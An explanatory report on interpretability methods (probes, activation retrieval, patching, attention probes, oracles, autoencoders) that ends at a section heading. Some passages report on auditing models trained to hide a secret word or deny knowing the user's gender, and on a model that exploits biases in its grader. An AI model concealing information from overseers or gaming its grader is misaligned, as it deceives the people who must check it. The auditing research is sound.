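# Activation Retrieval, Causal Intervention and Attention Patterns as Ways of Finding Concepts in Language Models

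## What it means to find a concept inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word. Along the way, it produces many intermediate numbers. Nobody chose what these numbers stand for, because the model learned to produce them in training. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what they mean. Much of this research looks for concepts. For example, a researcher may want to know whether and where in the network a model represents that a passage is legal text or that the user is female.

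Researchers look for concepts in three main ways. They search a store of the model's internal vectors for ones that resemble the vector they are studying. They change internal vectors and measure the effect on the output. They also look at which earlier words the model drew on at each step. All three methods rely on the same few parts of the model.

### Tokens, activations and attention heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sentence "The apple is in box A, the pear is in box B." has fourteen tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

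*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that much later work adopts. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. After ten layers, the vector at "apple" is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of those ten layers. In this report, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so reading the vector once per layer gives 1,344 activations for the example's fourteen tokens.

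A layer consists of an MLP, which processes each position separately, and attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. A head gives each available position a weight, and the weights add up to one. It then mixes information from those positions in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the current position. The weights are the head's attention pattern, and researchers say that a head "attends" to positions with large weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of positions is separate from the choice of what to copy from them.

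The activation at "apple" cannot contain anything about box A, because heads draw only on the current position and earlier ones, and the label comes four tokens later. The activation at "A" can contain something about the apple, but only if a head has copied it there. If the text continues with "Box A contains the", the model can predict "apple" only if information from sixteen tokens earlier is available at the last token, and it must not confuse the apple with the pear. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-7B on a task of this kind with seven boxes. It named the right object in 66% of cases, compared with 14% for guessing.

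### Concepts as directions

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a concept as a property or pattern that a model has learned to represent, described in terms that people can understand. Its examples include words that start with "anti-", direct objects, legal terminology and the names of capital cities. A property can meet only one part of this definition, because people can name properties that a given model does not represent, and a model may represent patterns that people have no word for.

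Many researchers expect a concept to be a direction in the space of activations, so that an activation further along the "legal text" direction comes from a more legal text. Bereska and Gavves (2024) collect the reasons in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. Much of the computation in these networks is matrix multiplication, which processes directions readily, whereas a nonlinear encoding would take several layers to decode. Simple linear classifiers can recover sentiment and many other properties from activations. Adding a concept direction to the activations while a model generates text (steering) can also change what it writes. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a model could represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, with some interference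 between them.

The hypothesis has exceptions. Bereska and Gavves cite work which found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which a single direction cannot describe, and use these circles to do arithmetic with dates. A model that had learned the board game Othello at first seemed to be another exception, because researchers who looked for which squares held black and white pieces could recover the board only with a nonlinear classifier. When others looked for which squares held the current player's own pieces and which held the opponent's, a linear classifier was enough. A search may therefore fail because the researcher has described the concept in terms that the model does not use.

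A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. In its linear form it is a dot product: multiply each number in the activation by a matching weight and add up the results. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands (the figures here are invented). Over many texts, tokens that name fruit have the average activation (3, 2, 2), and other tokens average (0, 2, −2). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 0, 4), and dividing by that vector's length, 5, gives the concept direction w = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Now apply it to two tokens of the example sentence:

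- "apple", with activation (2, 1, 3), scores 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6
- "box", with activation (1, 4, −1), scores 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 4 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2

The two averages score 3.4 and −1.6, so a sensible cutoff is the midpoint, 0.9. "Apple" scores above it and "box" below. The second number in each activation does not affect the score, however large it is, because it does not differ between fruit and other things.

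Subtracting averages is the simplest way to get the weights. More often, researchers label a set of texts and train a probe by finding the weights that best separate the labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that this requires someone to have already thought of the concept and defined it precisely enough to produce good labels. A probe can therefore only confirm the presence of a concept that someone already suspected was there.

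### Presence, use and route

Suppose the fruit probe gives a high score at the last token of "Box A contains the". We then know that this activation carries information about fruit. We don't know whether the model uses that information, that is, whether its next word would change if the information were missing. We also don't know how the information reached the last token. The sentence mentions two fruits, and the score could be high whether attention heads had copied the information from "apple" or from "pear".

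Researchers use activation retrieval to investigate which concepts are present in an activation. They compare the activation with a large store of others, each saved with the text it came from, and look for what the texts of the closest matches have in common. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) bases its method on this search. Unlike a trained probe, the method needs no list of concepts in advance.

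Researchers use interventions to test whether a model uses a concept. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. In steering, they add a concept direction to the model's activations. In both cases, the evidence is the change in the model's output.

Attention patterns provide evidence about the route information takes through a model. Prakash and colleagues found that, at the last token, the heads with the most direct influence on Llama-7B's answer attend mainly to the correct object. This suggests that the model retrieves the object directly from the position where the text named it, rather than first attaching the apple to box A and later looking up the contents at the label.

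The methods overlap in practice. Prakash and colleagues first picked out those heads by a form of patching, then read their attention. An attention weight shows where a head copies from but not what it copies. To separate the two, *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes an experiment on a similar box task that moved only the attention patterns of selected heads from one run into another. The answer should shift to whatever object the original text has at the new address if those heads choose the address, or to the object from the other text if they carry the object itself.

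### Observing and intervening

A barometer's needle falls before a storm, so it can be used to forecast storms quite well. But pushing the needle down by hand would not bring rain, because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. Observation alone shows only that two things vary together, which could happen because the first causes the second or because a third thing causes both. We can tell these cases apart by moving the needle, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether a storm follows.

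An activation can predict a model's behaviour without causing it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If the activation h at some layer predicts which prompts a model refuses to answer, so that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal), a researcher can decode refusal from that layer. The layer may still have no part in producing the refusal, since an earlier layer may encode some other concept, perhaps the topic of the request, that affects both h and the refusal. To test whether the layer has an effect, the researcher sets the activation to a value h′, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how often the model refuses, written p(refusal | do(h := h′)). If refusals become more or less frequent, the activation at that layer influences them, at least on the prompts tested.

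Joshi and colleagues take the distinction from Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", on which claims on a higher rung need a higher kind of evidence. The top rung, above intervention, covers questions about a single past case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular prompt, instead of giving a harmful answer, if the activation had been different.

The point applies to every method that leaves the model unchanged. Bereska and Gavves class probes as observational methods, along with sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features) and methods that collect the texts on which a component is most active. Activation retrieval and reading attention patterns belong in the same class. However, the model uses attention weights in its own computation, whereas a probe's score is computed separately by the researcher and may have no counterpart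 in the model. Even so, a large attention weight does not guarantee a large effect, because the head may copy little that matters from that position, or later layers may not use what it copies.

Researchers' wording sometimes goes beyond these limits. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the evidence supported. They attribute this to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings, because verbs such as "encodes" sound causal to some readers and not to others.

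### Attention-pattern probes and attention probes

One attention pattern on one prompt can suggest what a head does. For example, *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 XL, the five heads that patching had marked as most important attended strongly to the "A" in "Move the watch into Box A". An attention-pattern probe makes such readings systematic by computing a score or classifier from attention weights, usually over many texts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) contains a simple one for a box task: the share of 500 examples in which a head attends more strongly to the correct object than to any other token. For "Box A contains the", the head passes if its largest weight falls on "apple".

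Despite its name, an attention probe is a probe on activations. It addresses the problem of turning a text's many activations into a single classification. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines the plain linear version as the average of the dot products over all tokens. Averaging can hide a concept that appears at only a few positions. If "apple" and "pear" each score 3.6 in the invented example and the other twelve tokens score −0.2, the average is 0.34, well below the cutoff that separated single tokens. Using only the last token does not reliably solve this. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that an activation holds compressed and filtered context from earlier tokens, and that combining positions recovers information that no single position retains.

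EleutherAI's *attention probes* therefore replace the fixed average with a small attention layer that belongs to the probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they work. A trained vector scores every token, the scores are converted into weights that add up to one, and a linear classifier takes the weighted average of the activations as its input. If the two fruits received 90% of the weight and the other tokens shared the rest, the example sentence would score 3.22 instead of 0.34. Because these weights are learned by training the probe, they show which positions help it classify but are not evidence of which positions the model's own heads attended to. An attention-pattern probe uses the model's own attention weights, so it can provide evidence about the route information takes between positions.

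### The dispute over intervention

Sharkey and colleagues argue that researchers should use probing only to generate hypotheses, because a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Confirming a hypothesis takes further work, such as an intervention. Joshi and colleagues concede that this work requires many experiments and human judgement of the results. Balasubramanian and Feizi, however, found concepts by retrieval and linear algebra alone, and outperformed trained tools on most of their tests. They note that their method lacks causal interventions and attention-pattern probes, which it might need for concepts that a model computes in several steps or that no single direction isolates.

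Some researchers would not insist on a causal account. Joshi and colleagues describe this pragmatic position, which they attribute to Neel Nanda and colleagues, as choosing practical tasks that stand in for the real goal and judging a method by how well it does on them. On that view, a probe that reliably detects what it should is worth using, whether or not the model uses the direction the probe reads. Joshi and colleagues reply that good results on a test carry over to new conditions only if the test has ruled out other internal explanations that would fit it equally well but fail elsewhere. Both sides want methods that work outside the laboratory, but they disagree about how much researchers can learn about a model's concepts without intervening.

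## The case for searching stored activations

Researchers train both sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and activation oracles on large collections of activations. An SAE learns a fixed list of features from them. An activation oracle is a language model, usually a copy of the one under study, that learns to answer questions about an activation inserted into it, such as "What is the gender of the user?" Balasubramanian and Feizi ask whether either tool reveals anything that researchers could not find by searching the data it was trained on.

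They suggest thinking of both tools as a "lossy database". A JPEG file is smaller than the original photograph because it leaves out detail that can't be recovered from the file. Training similarly compresses a huge collection of activations into a list of features or a set of model weights. Concepts that were rare in the collection may drop out, and adding them means training again. The alternative is to keep the collection and search it when a question comes up. If the search answers the question as well as the trained tool does, the training probably contributed little to that answer.

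This view fits an earlier experiment, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with an SAE succeeded if the SAE had learned from the same data as the model, but failed if its training data left out the documents behind the misbehaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE may therefore be a complicated form of "semantic search".

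### How HARP works

Balasubramanian and Feizi's system, HARP (Hypothesis-driven Agentic Retrieval and Probing), combines a database of activations with an agent, a language model (gpt-4o-mini) that can call a few tools. To build the database, they took about 3,900 documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text, and ran them through the model under study. They saved each token's activation at one layer along with a short stretch of the surrounding text, which produced 26 million pairs of activation and text. The SAE they compared with HARP was trained on about a billion activations.

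Raw activations are hard to search because they have so much in common. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) point in almost the same direction. If the average activation is (100, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles. HARP therefore subtracts the average from every activation before storing it. It also removes from each query the ten directions along which the stored activations vary most (their top ten principal components), because these mostly reflect variation unrelated to content. An optional filter skips matches on punctuation and common words such as "the".

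The agent never receives the text that produced the target activation. To find the concepts in it, the agent works through a loop:

1. It searches for the nearest neighbours of the target, meaning the stored activations that have the largest dot products with it. It usually retrieves about ten and reads the text around each.
2. It looks for a theme that the texts share, such as music.
3. It builds a concept direction by subtracting averages, as in the fruit probe, using activations that fit the theme and some that do not.
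4. It removes that direction from the target ("projects it out").
5. It searches again with what is left. If the theme has gone from the new matches, it keeps the concept and looks for another. If the theme is still there, it builds a better direction or removes a group of three to five directions at once.

HARP returns a list of concepts, along with the direction for each one and a record of every search. A researcher can check the directions and the record, whereas an oracle returns only its answer.

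### Separating concepts that overlap

The fourth step is simple when concept directions are at right angles, but often they are not. In an invented example, suppose the target activation is a = (3, 2, 0.5), the direction for "legislation" is u₁ = (1, 0, 0), and the direction for "taxation" is u₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both directions have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so they overlap considerably. The activation scores 3 on legislation and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 on taxation.

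To remove legislation, we subtract 3 × u₁ from a, which leaves (0, 2, 0.5). The score on taxation falls from 3.4 to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, although we removed only legislation. If we had removed taxation first, we would have subtracted 3.4 × u₂, which leaves (0.96, −0.72, 0.5). The score on legislation would then have fallen from 3 to 0.96. Whichever concept we remove second looks weaker than it did at the start.

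HARP reduces this problem by refitting all the accepted directions together to the original activation each time. The best fit here is 1.5 × u₁ + 2.5 × u₂ = (3, 2, 0), which leaves (0, 0, 0.5) whichever concept came first. However, the fitted amount of legislation falls from 3 to 1.5 when we include taxation. HARP ranks its concepts by these amounts, so the apparent importance of one concept depends on which others the agent has accepted. The order can also affect which concepts the agent finds, because each search starts from what the earlier removals have left.

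A more basic limit is that the test for accepting a concept doesn't show whether the model uses that concept. The agent removes a direction from its own copy of the vector and never runs the model on the result. If a theme then disappears from the next set of matches, this shows that the direction accounts for the resemblance between the target and those stored activations. A taxation theme would disappear in the same way even if the model ignored taxation completely. The test is also not strict in practice, because the agent's instructions require it to return a fixed number of concepts and to accept its best attempt at one that fails the test rather than leave a gap.

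### Finding the main concepts in a passage

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP on Gemma-2-9B, an open nine-billion-parameter model from Google, against an existing SAE and an existing oracle. To test concept discovery, they used 200 summaries of US Congress bills from the BILLS dataset and 200 short Wikipedia paragraphs from the WIKI dataset. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each passage and used each method to find the five main concepts in the resulting vector. Another language model then judged how important each concept was to the passage and how much of the passage the five covered together. It also made the same judgements against lists of concepts written by people.

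HARP did best on both measures and both datasets. Balasubramanian and Feizi report that it improved coverage by 1.9 times over the SAE and 1.6 times over the oracle. About a quarter of the oracle's later concepts on BILLS, and almost a third on WIKI, were near-duplicates of earlier ones. The SAE's labels tended to be vague, and the judge had instructions to give low marks to generic concepts such as "legal language". Those instructions make sense for finding out what a bill is about, but a model that reads a bill may well represent "legal language", and in that case reporting it is not an error.

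A high score on this test shows that a method can recover a passage's main concepts, which anyone could list by reading the passage. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes a related problem called "text inversion": an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from the reconstruction, without picking up anything else the model represents. The same objection applies to HARP, which works by finding similar texts.

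HARP did poorly on BILLS at first because the database contained so little legal text that none of the nearest activations reflected what the bills were about. Balasubramanian and Feizi added a small set of legal documents, none of them from the test, and performance recovered. They present this as an advantage of retrieval, since an SAE or an oracle would need retraining, but it depends on knowing what is missing. A researcher studying an unfamiliar activation without reference answers would still have received the required number of concepts and might not have noticed that relevant text was missing.

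### Detecting concepts and steering with them

The remaining tests ask for something more specific than a list of themes. This table gives their results:

| Test | Measure | HARP | Oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | AUC, all negatives | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Concept detection | AUC, hard negatives only | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steering | Judge's combined score, out of 2 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.02 |
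| Secret words | Correct or closely related guesses | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| User's gender | Correct answers | 94% | 91% | 72% |

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested detection on ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark whose creators had already found that simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering. Each method had to give higher scores to texts that contain a concept than to texts that do not (the negatives). AUC is the probability that a method scores a random text containing the concept higher than a random negative, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hard negatives are close to the concept without containing it. For example, one of the concepts is references to JSON, a data format, and a hard negative would be code that handles data but never mentions JSON.

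HARP's lead over the oracle is only 0.015 on the full set but 0.1 on the hard negatives. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that the oracle relies partly on surface cues. But there are only 48 hard negatives across the ten concepts, and the two methods did not receive the same input. HARP took the highest score at any token, while the oracle received one average over the whole text. Averaging can dilute a concept, so it may account for some of the gap, regardless of how well the oracle reads activations. Averaging would not explain the SAE's low score, since the SAE also used the highest value at any token.

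HARP does not search its database in this test. The agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, runs them through the model, and subtracts one average activation from the other. This produces a linear probe from examples written by a language model. Its success supports the claim that detecting these concepts does not require a tool that takes a lot of compute to train, but is not evidence for retrieval.

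Balasubramanian and Feizi steered with one direction per concept, at layer 31. A judge rated each text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. With the SAE's features, only one of the ten concepts (JSON) ever scored above zero. HARP did better, but still scored only 0.20 out of 2. Its directions often introduced the concept, with an average concept rating of 0.78, but steering strongly enough to express an unusual concept tended to damage the rest of the text.

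Steering is the only test that intervenes on the model, so it provides HARP's only causal evidence. Adding some of these directions changes what the model writes, but this does not show that the model normally relies on them. HARP does not use steering to test the concepts it discovers in an activation.

### Secret words and hidden assumptions

The last two tests use models trained to hide information. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appears in neither the training conversations nor the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. They trained other versions to answer as if the user were female, or male, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. Training on a narrow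 set of examples can leave unusual traces in a model's activations, which would make the secret too easy to find, so they mixed in at least ten times as many unrelated conversations.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested 20 secret words with ten prompts each, such as "Hint me". HARP took one activation from the point just before the model's reply, ran a single search with it, and guessed a word from the theme of the ten nearest texts. A guess also counted as correct if a judge considered it closely related to the secret word, as "stone" is to "rock". Balasubramanian and Feizi say in their abstract that HARP outperforms both SAEs and oracles on tasks including secret elicitation, but in their figure for secret words the oracle leads by 80% to 73%. The difference is 14 guesses out of 200, and the ten prompts are so alike that the test is closer to 20 separate trials than to 200.

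They argue that since one search achieves most of the oracle's score, the oracle must also succeed largely by retrieval. This does not follow from the scores alone, because two methods can reach similar results in different ways. The secret may also be unusually easy to read at the layer they chose, at or near layer 32. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) applied the logit lens, a technique that turns an activation from a middle layer into next-word predictions. While the model gave hints about "smile", the word's probability peaked at around layers 30 to 37.

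Cywiński and colleagues were best able to find the secret with methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs, not its activations. In one of these, they wrote the start of the model's reply ("My secret is:") and let the model finish it. SAEs and the logit lens also helped, but less. The game is therefore a weak test of whether training adds something that simpler methods miss. Balasubramanian and Feizi call for benchmarks that would test this properly.

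HARP came first on gender, with 94% against the oracle's 91%. It did better than the oracle on ordinary questions but worse when the prompt asked about the user directly. The agent again did not search the database. It built a direction from sentence pairs such as "The doctor said she would call back" and the same sentence with "he". It then subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's at words like "I" and "my", and checked which side of the direction the difference fell on. Like any probe, this works only for a concept the researcher already suspects. It also needs the original model.

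Of the tests described here, only concept discovery and secret words depend on searching stored activations, and the oracle performed best on one of them. The claim that simple linear methods can compete with these trained tools has broader support than the claim in the paper's title that retrieval is enough.

### Reading a concept from its best examples

Researchers interpreted activations through example texts long before HARP. The usual method is to choose a neuron (one of the numbers in the activation) or a direction, find the texts that score highest on it, and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how this can mislead. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, an earlier language model, and read the ten highest-scoring sentences for each neuron in a sample.

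The top sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each collection of text. Those from the website Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described someone pulling an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each collection on its own would have supported a confident label, but the labels would have been different. The neurons in the study had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

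Bolukbasi and colleagues then repeated the exercise with random directions. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences for 82% of the random directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences picked at random. The researchers attribute this mainly to how the model arranges its activations. Sentences about similar things form clusters, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same few clusters, so they resemble one another even if the direction means nothing. For the same reason, grouping activations into clusters and reading the texts in each can reveal a topic such as mathematics even if no direction leads to more and more mathematical texts.

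The illusion matters for HARP because its agent also looks for a theme in about ten top matches. The first search is fairly safe, since it starts from an activation that a real text produced. Later searches start from the vector left after several removals. No text produced that vector, so its nearest neighbours might share a theme for the same reason that those of a random direction do. Using a varied collection should help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile partly for this reason, noting that a pattern is more meaningful if it holds across several of its sources, but added that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responds most strongly in only one kind of text. HARP's instructions include a warning to the agent about an extreme case, in which all the matches are near-identical passages from one document.

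SAE labels have the same weakness, because they usually come from a language model that has read a feature's top examples. Someone also has to choose which of the many active features to report. Common features tend to be uninformative, so Cywiński and colleagues give rarer ones more weight by multiplying a feature's average activation by ln(1/d), where d is the fraction of all tokens on which the feature is active. A feature with activation 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores 5 × 0.69 = 3.5, while one with activation 2 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 2 × 6.9 = 13.8. Balasubramanian and Feizi used a version of this formula for their SAE comparison, so their SAE results also depend on how features were selected and how good the labels were.

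### Tools that answer in words

Activation oracles avoid fixed labels by answering free-form questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do this and found that more varied training data improved them. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the training had three parts: answering questions about a model that had received special instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after an activation. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. The audited models had been altered, but the oracles had trained only on activations from the original models.

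This flexibility makes an oracle's answers harder to trust. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose activations encode several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle might infer that conclusion from the clues and wrongly attribute it to the model. Oracles also produce made-up answers. On the secret-word game, Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle gave the exact word 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only answers that at least eight attempts agreed on, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced such an answer.

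Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe activations in words without needing a question. One language model writes the description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The two train together to reduce the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The trained systems captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Their descriptions usually get the general theme right but often get details wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention.

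Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies in other ways. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, and the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". They changed the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and about half the time it rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. In another case, the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, and the researchers later found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

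The most direct evidence from natural language autoencoders against the "lossy database" view comes from an audit of a model that exploits known biases in the system used to grade it. The model had learned about these biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the biases and sometimes named the study, but it cannot have retrieved this information from its training texts, which contained none of those documents. The information probably came from the audited model's own weights, since the autoencoder started as a copy of that model. Balasubramanian and Feizi accept that an oracle built from the same base model might have this advantage, but they did not test HARP against natural language autoencoders.

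*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) reports a related result with a much smaller trained component, an adapter that helps a model describe its own activations. The adapter recovered "bridge entities", the unstated middle steps in a chain of reasoning. For example, if someone asks where a film's director was born, the director is the bridge entity. These entities appeared in neither the prompt nor the response, so reconstructing the text would not be enough to find them. A search might also find them if the database held other texts about them.

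### How far the evidence goes

All of HARP's results come from one model and about one layer. The detection and steering tests cover ten concepts, and language models judged the discovery and steering results and the near misses on secret words. Balasubramanian and Feizi give no error bars but state that the bars would be much smaller than the effects. That claim is hard to accept without seeing the error bars when the lead is 0.015 averaged over ten concepts.

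HARP's tools can only search, average, subtract and project, always on activations from a single layer. According to the HARP paper, concepts that these tools cannot find, including any that the model encodes nonlinearly, "would require richer tools (e.g. causal interventions or attention-pattern probes) to surface".

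## The case for intervening on activations

Balasubramanian and Feizi name causal interventions as one of the two richer tools. Researchers who rely on interventions treat "the model uses gender" as a claim about what the model would write if the gender it represents changed and nothing else did. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the general principle that a network has a particular causal structure if certain counterfactual statements about interventions on it are true.

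*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When "nurse" was changed to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The ratio rose more than ninetyfold, but this doesn't show which parts of the model were responsible.

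To find those parts, Vig and colleagues used a method from medical statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. In a model, a neuron or attention head can similarly carry part of a word's effect on the output. The researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt but set one component to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the component's indirect effect. Researchers can run a model on the same sentence with and without a change, whereas they can't observe the same patient both taking and not taking a drug at the same time.

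In sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation depends on whom "she" refers to. Vig and colleagues replaced attention weights in GPT-2 small with those from the same sentence with "he" in place of "she". Replacing the weights in 10 of the model's 144 attention heads had as much effect as replacing them in all 144.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, compared interventions with probes directly. They trained a version of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then looked for where it computes how the objects of the two sentences relate (every old book is a book, for example). A probe could read this relation at nearly every location they tried, but interventions showed that the model used it at only a few. The comparison covers one kind of task, but it shows that a probe can find information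 at many locations where the model doesn't use it.

### Activation patching step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching because it lets a researcher change one piece of information and hold the rest constant. The box sentence from earlier can serve as an example, with a metric based on logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before computing probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a difference of 3 means one token is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely as the other.

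1. Write two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt is "The apple is in box A, the pear is in box B. Box A contains the". The corrupted prompt swaps the apple and the pear.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one position with the saved clean one. The later layers compute their outputs from the replacement.
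5. Measure how far the output has moved, here by the logit of "apple" minus the logit of "pear".
6. Repeat for other layers and positions.

Suppose the difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −3.0 in the corrupted run and 1.2 in the patched run (the figures are invented). To compare patches, researchers often convert the result to a normalised effect:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.2 − (−3.0)) / (3.0 − (−3.0)) = 4.2 / 6.0 = 0.70

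A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean behaviour scores 1. This patch restores 70% of the difference, so the activation carries much of the information the model uses to identify the fruit in box A.

The score can be misleading, because a patch that damaged the model so badly that it no longer preferred either fruit would bring the logit difference to 0 and give a normalised effect of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this problem and advise checking each answer's logit separately, but they still trust the logit difference more than other metrics. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and their effects on logits roughly add up too. Effects on probabilities are less regular, since adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. Counting correct answers is cruder still,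 because a patch that moved the difference in the example from −3.0 to −0.1 would count as having no effect.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also copy corrupted activations into a clean run, called noising, to test whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are separate questions and illustrate the point with two small circuits.

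Two components that both feed the output can form an AND circuit, where the model answers correctly only if both carry the clean information, or an OR circuit, where either is enough.

| Circuit | Copy clean A into the corrupted run | Copy corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The model fails |
| OR | The model answers correctly | No effect, because B is still clean |

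Patching B alone gives the same results. A researcher who only tried to restore the behaviour would miss both parts of the AND circuit, and one who only tried to break it would miss both parts of the OR circuit. Real models contain both structures. A head that depends on an earlier head can behave like part of an AND circuit, and heads that do the same thing can behave like an OR circuit. So the model may still use a component even if patching it alone has no effect.

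Denoising also makes the effects of earlier components look like the effect of a later one. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, copying in the neuron's clean value is enough to restore "Prize", because that value already reflects what the head did. Copying in only the head's clean output doesn't restore it, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising, by contrast, shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and both words.

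### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Patching can only show how a model handles the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the apple and the pear changes which object is in box A, but the box holds a fruit either way. Even if a fruit probe scored highly at the last token in both runs, we couldn't learn from this experiment whether the model uses "fruit". To test that, we would need a corrupted prompt with a tool, such as a hammer, in box A, and a metric that compares fruits in general with tools in general.

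Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Different changes to the prompt test different concepts:

- With "The Louvre is in" as the other prompt, patching finds where the model represents the landmark or recalls facts about it.
- With an Italian translation, it finds where the model represents the language.
- Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" reveals what determines which fact the model recalls.

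These comparisons cannot find a component that responds the same way to both prompts. For instance, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish between the two leaders, but it will miss any that represent only that the answer should be a country. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes when exploring and a much wider set of changes when confirming an explanation. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the kinds of prompts tested.

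Patching, like probing, can test only concepts that someone has already thought of. But a researcher could use the matches from activation retrieval to choose pairs of prompts for patching.

### Removing components and tracing connections

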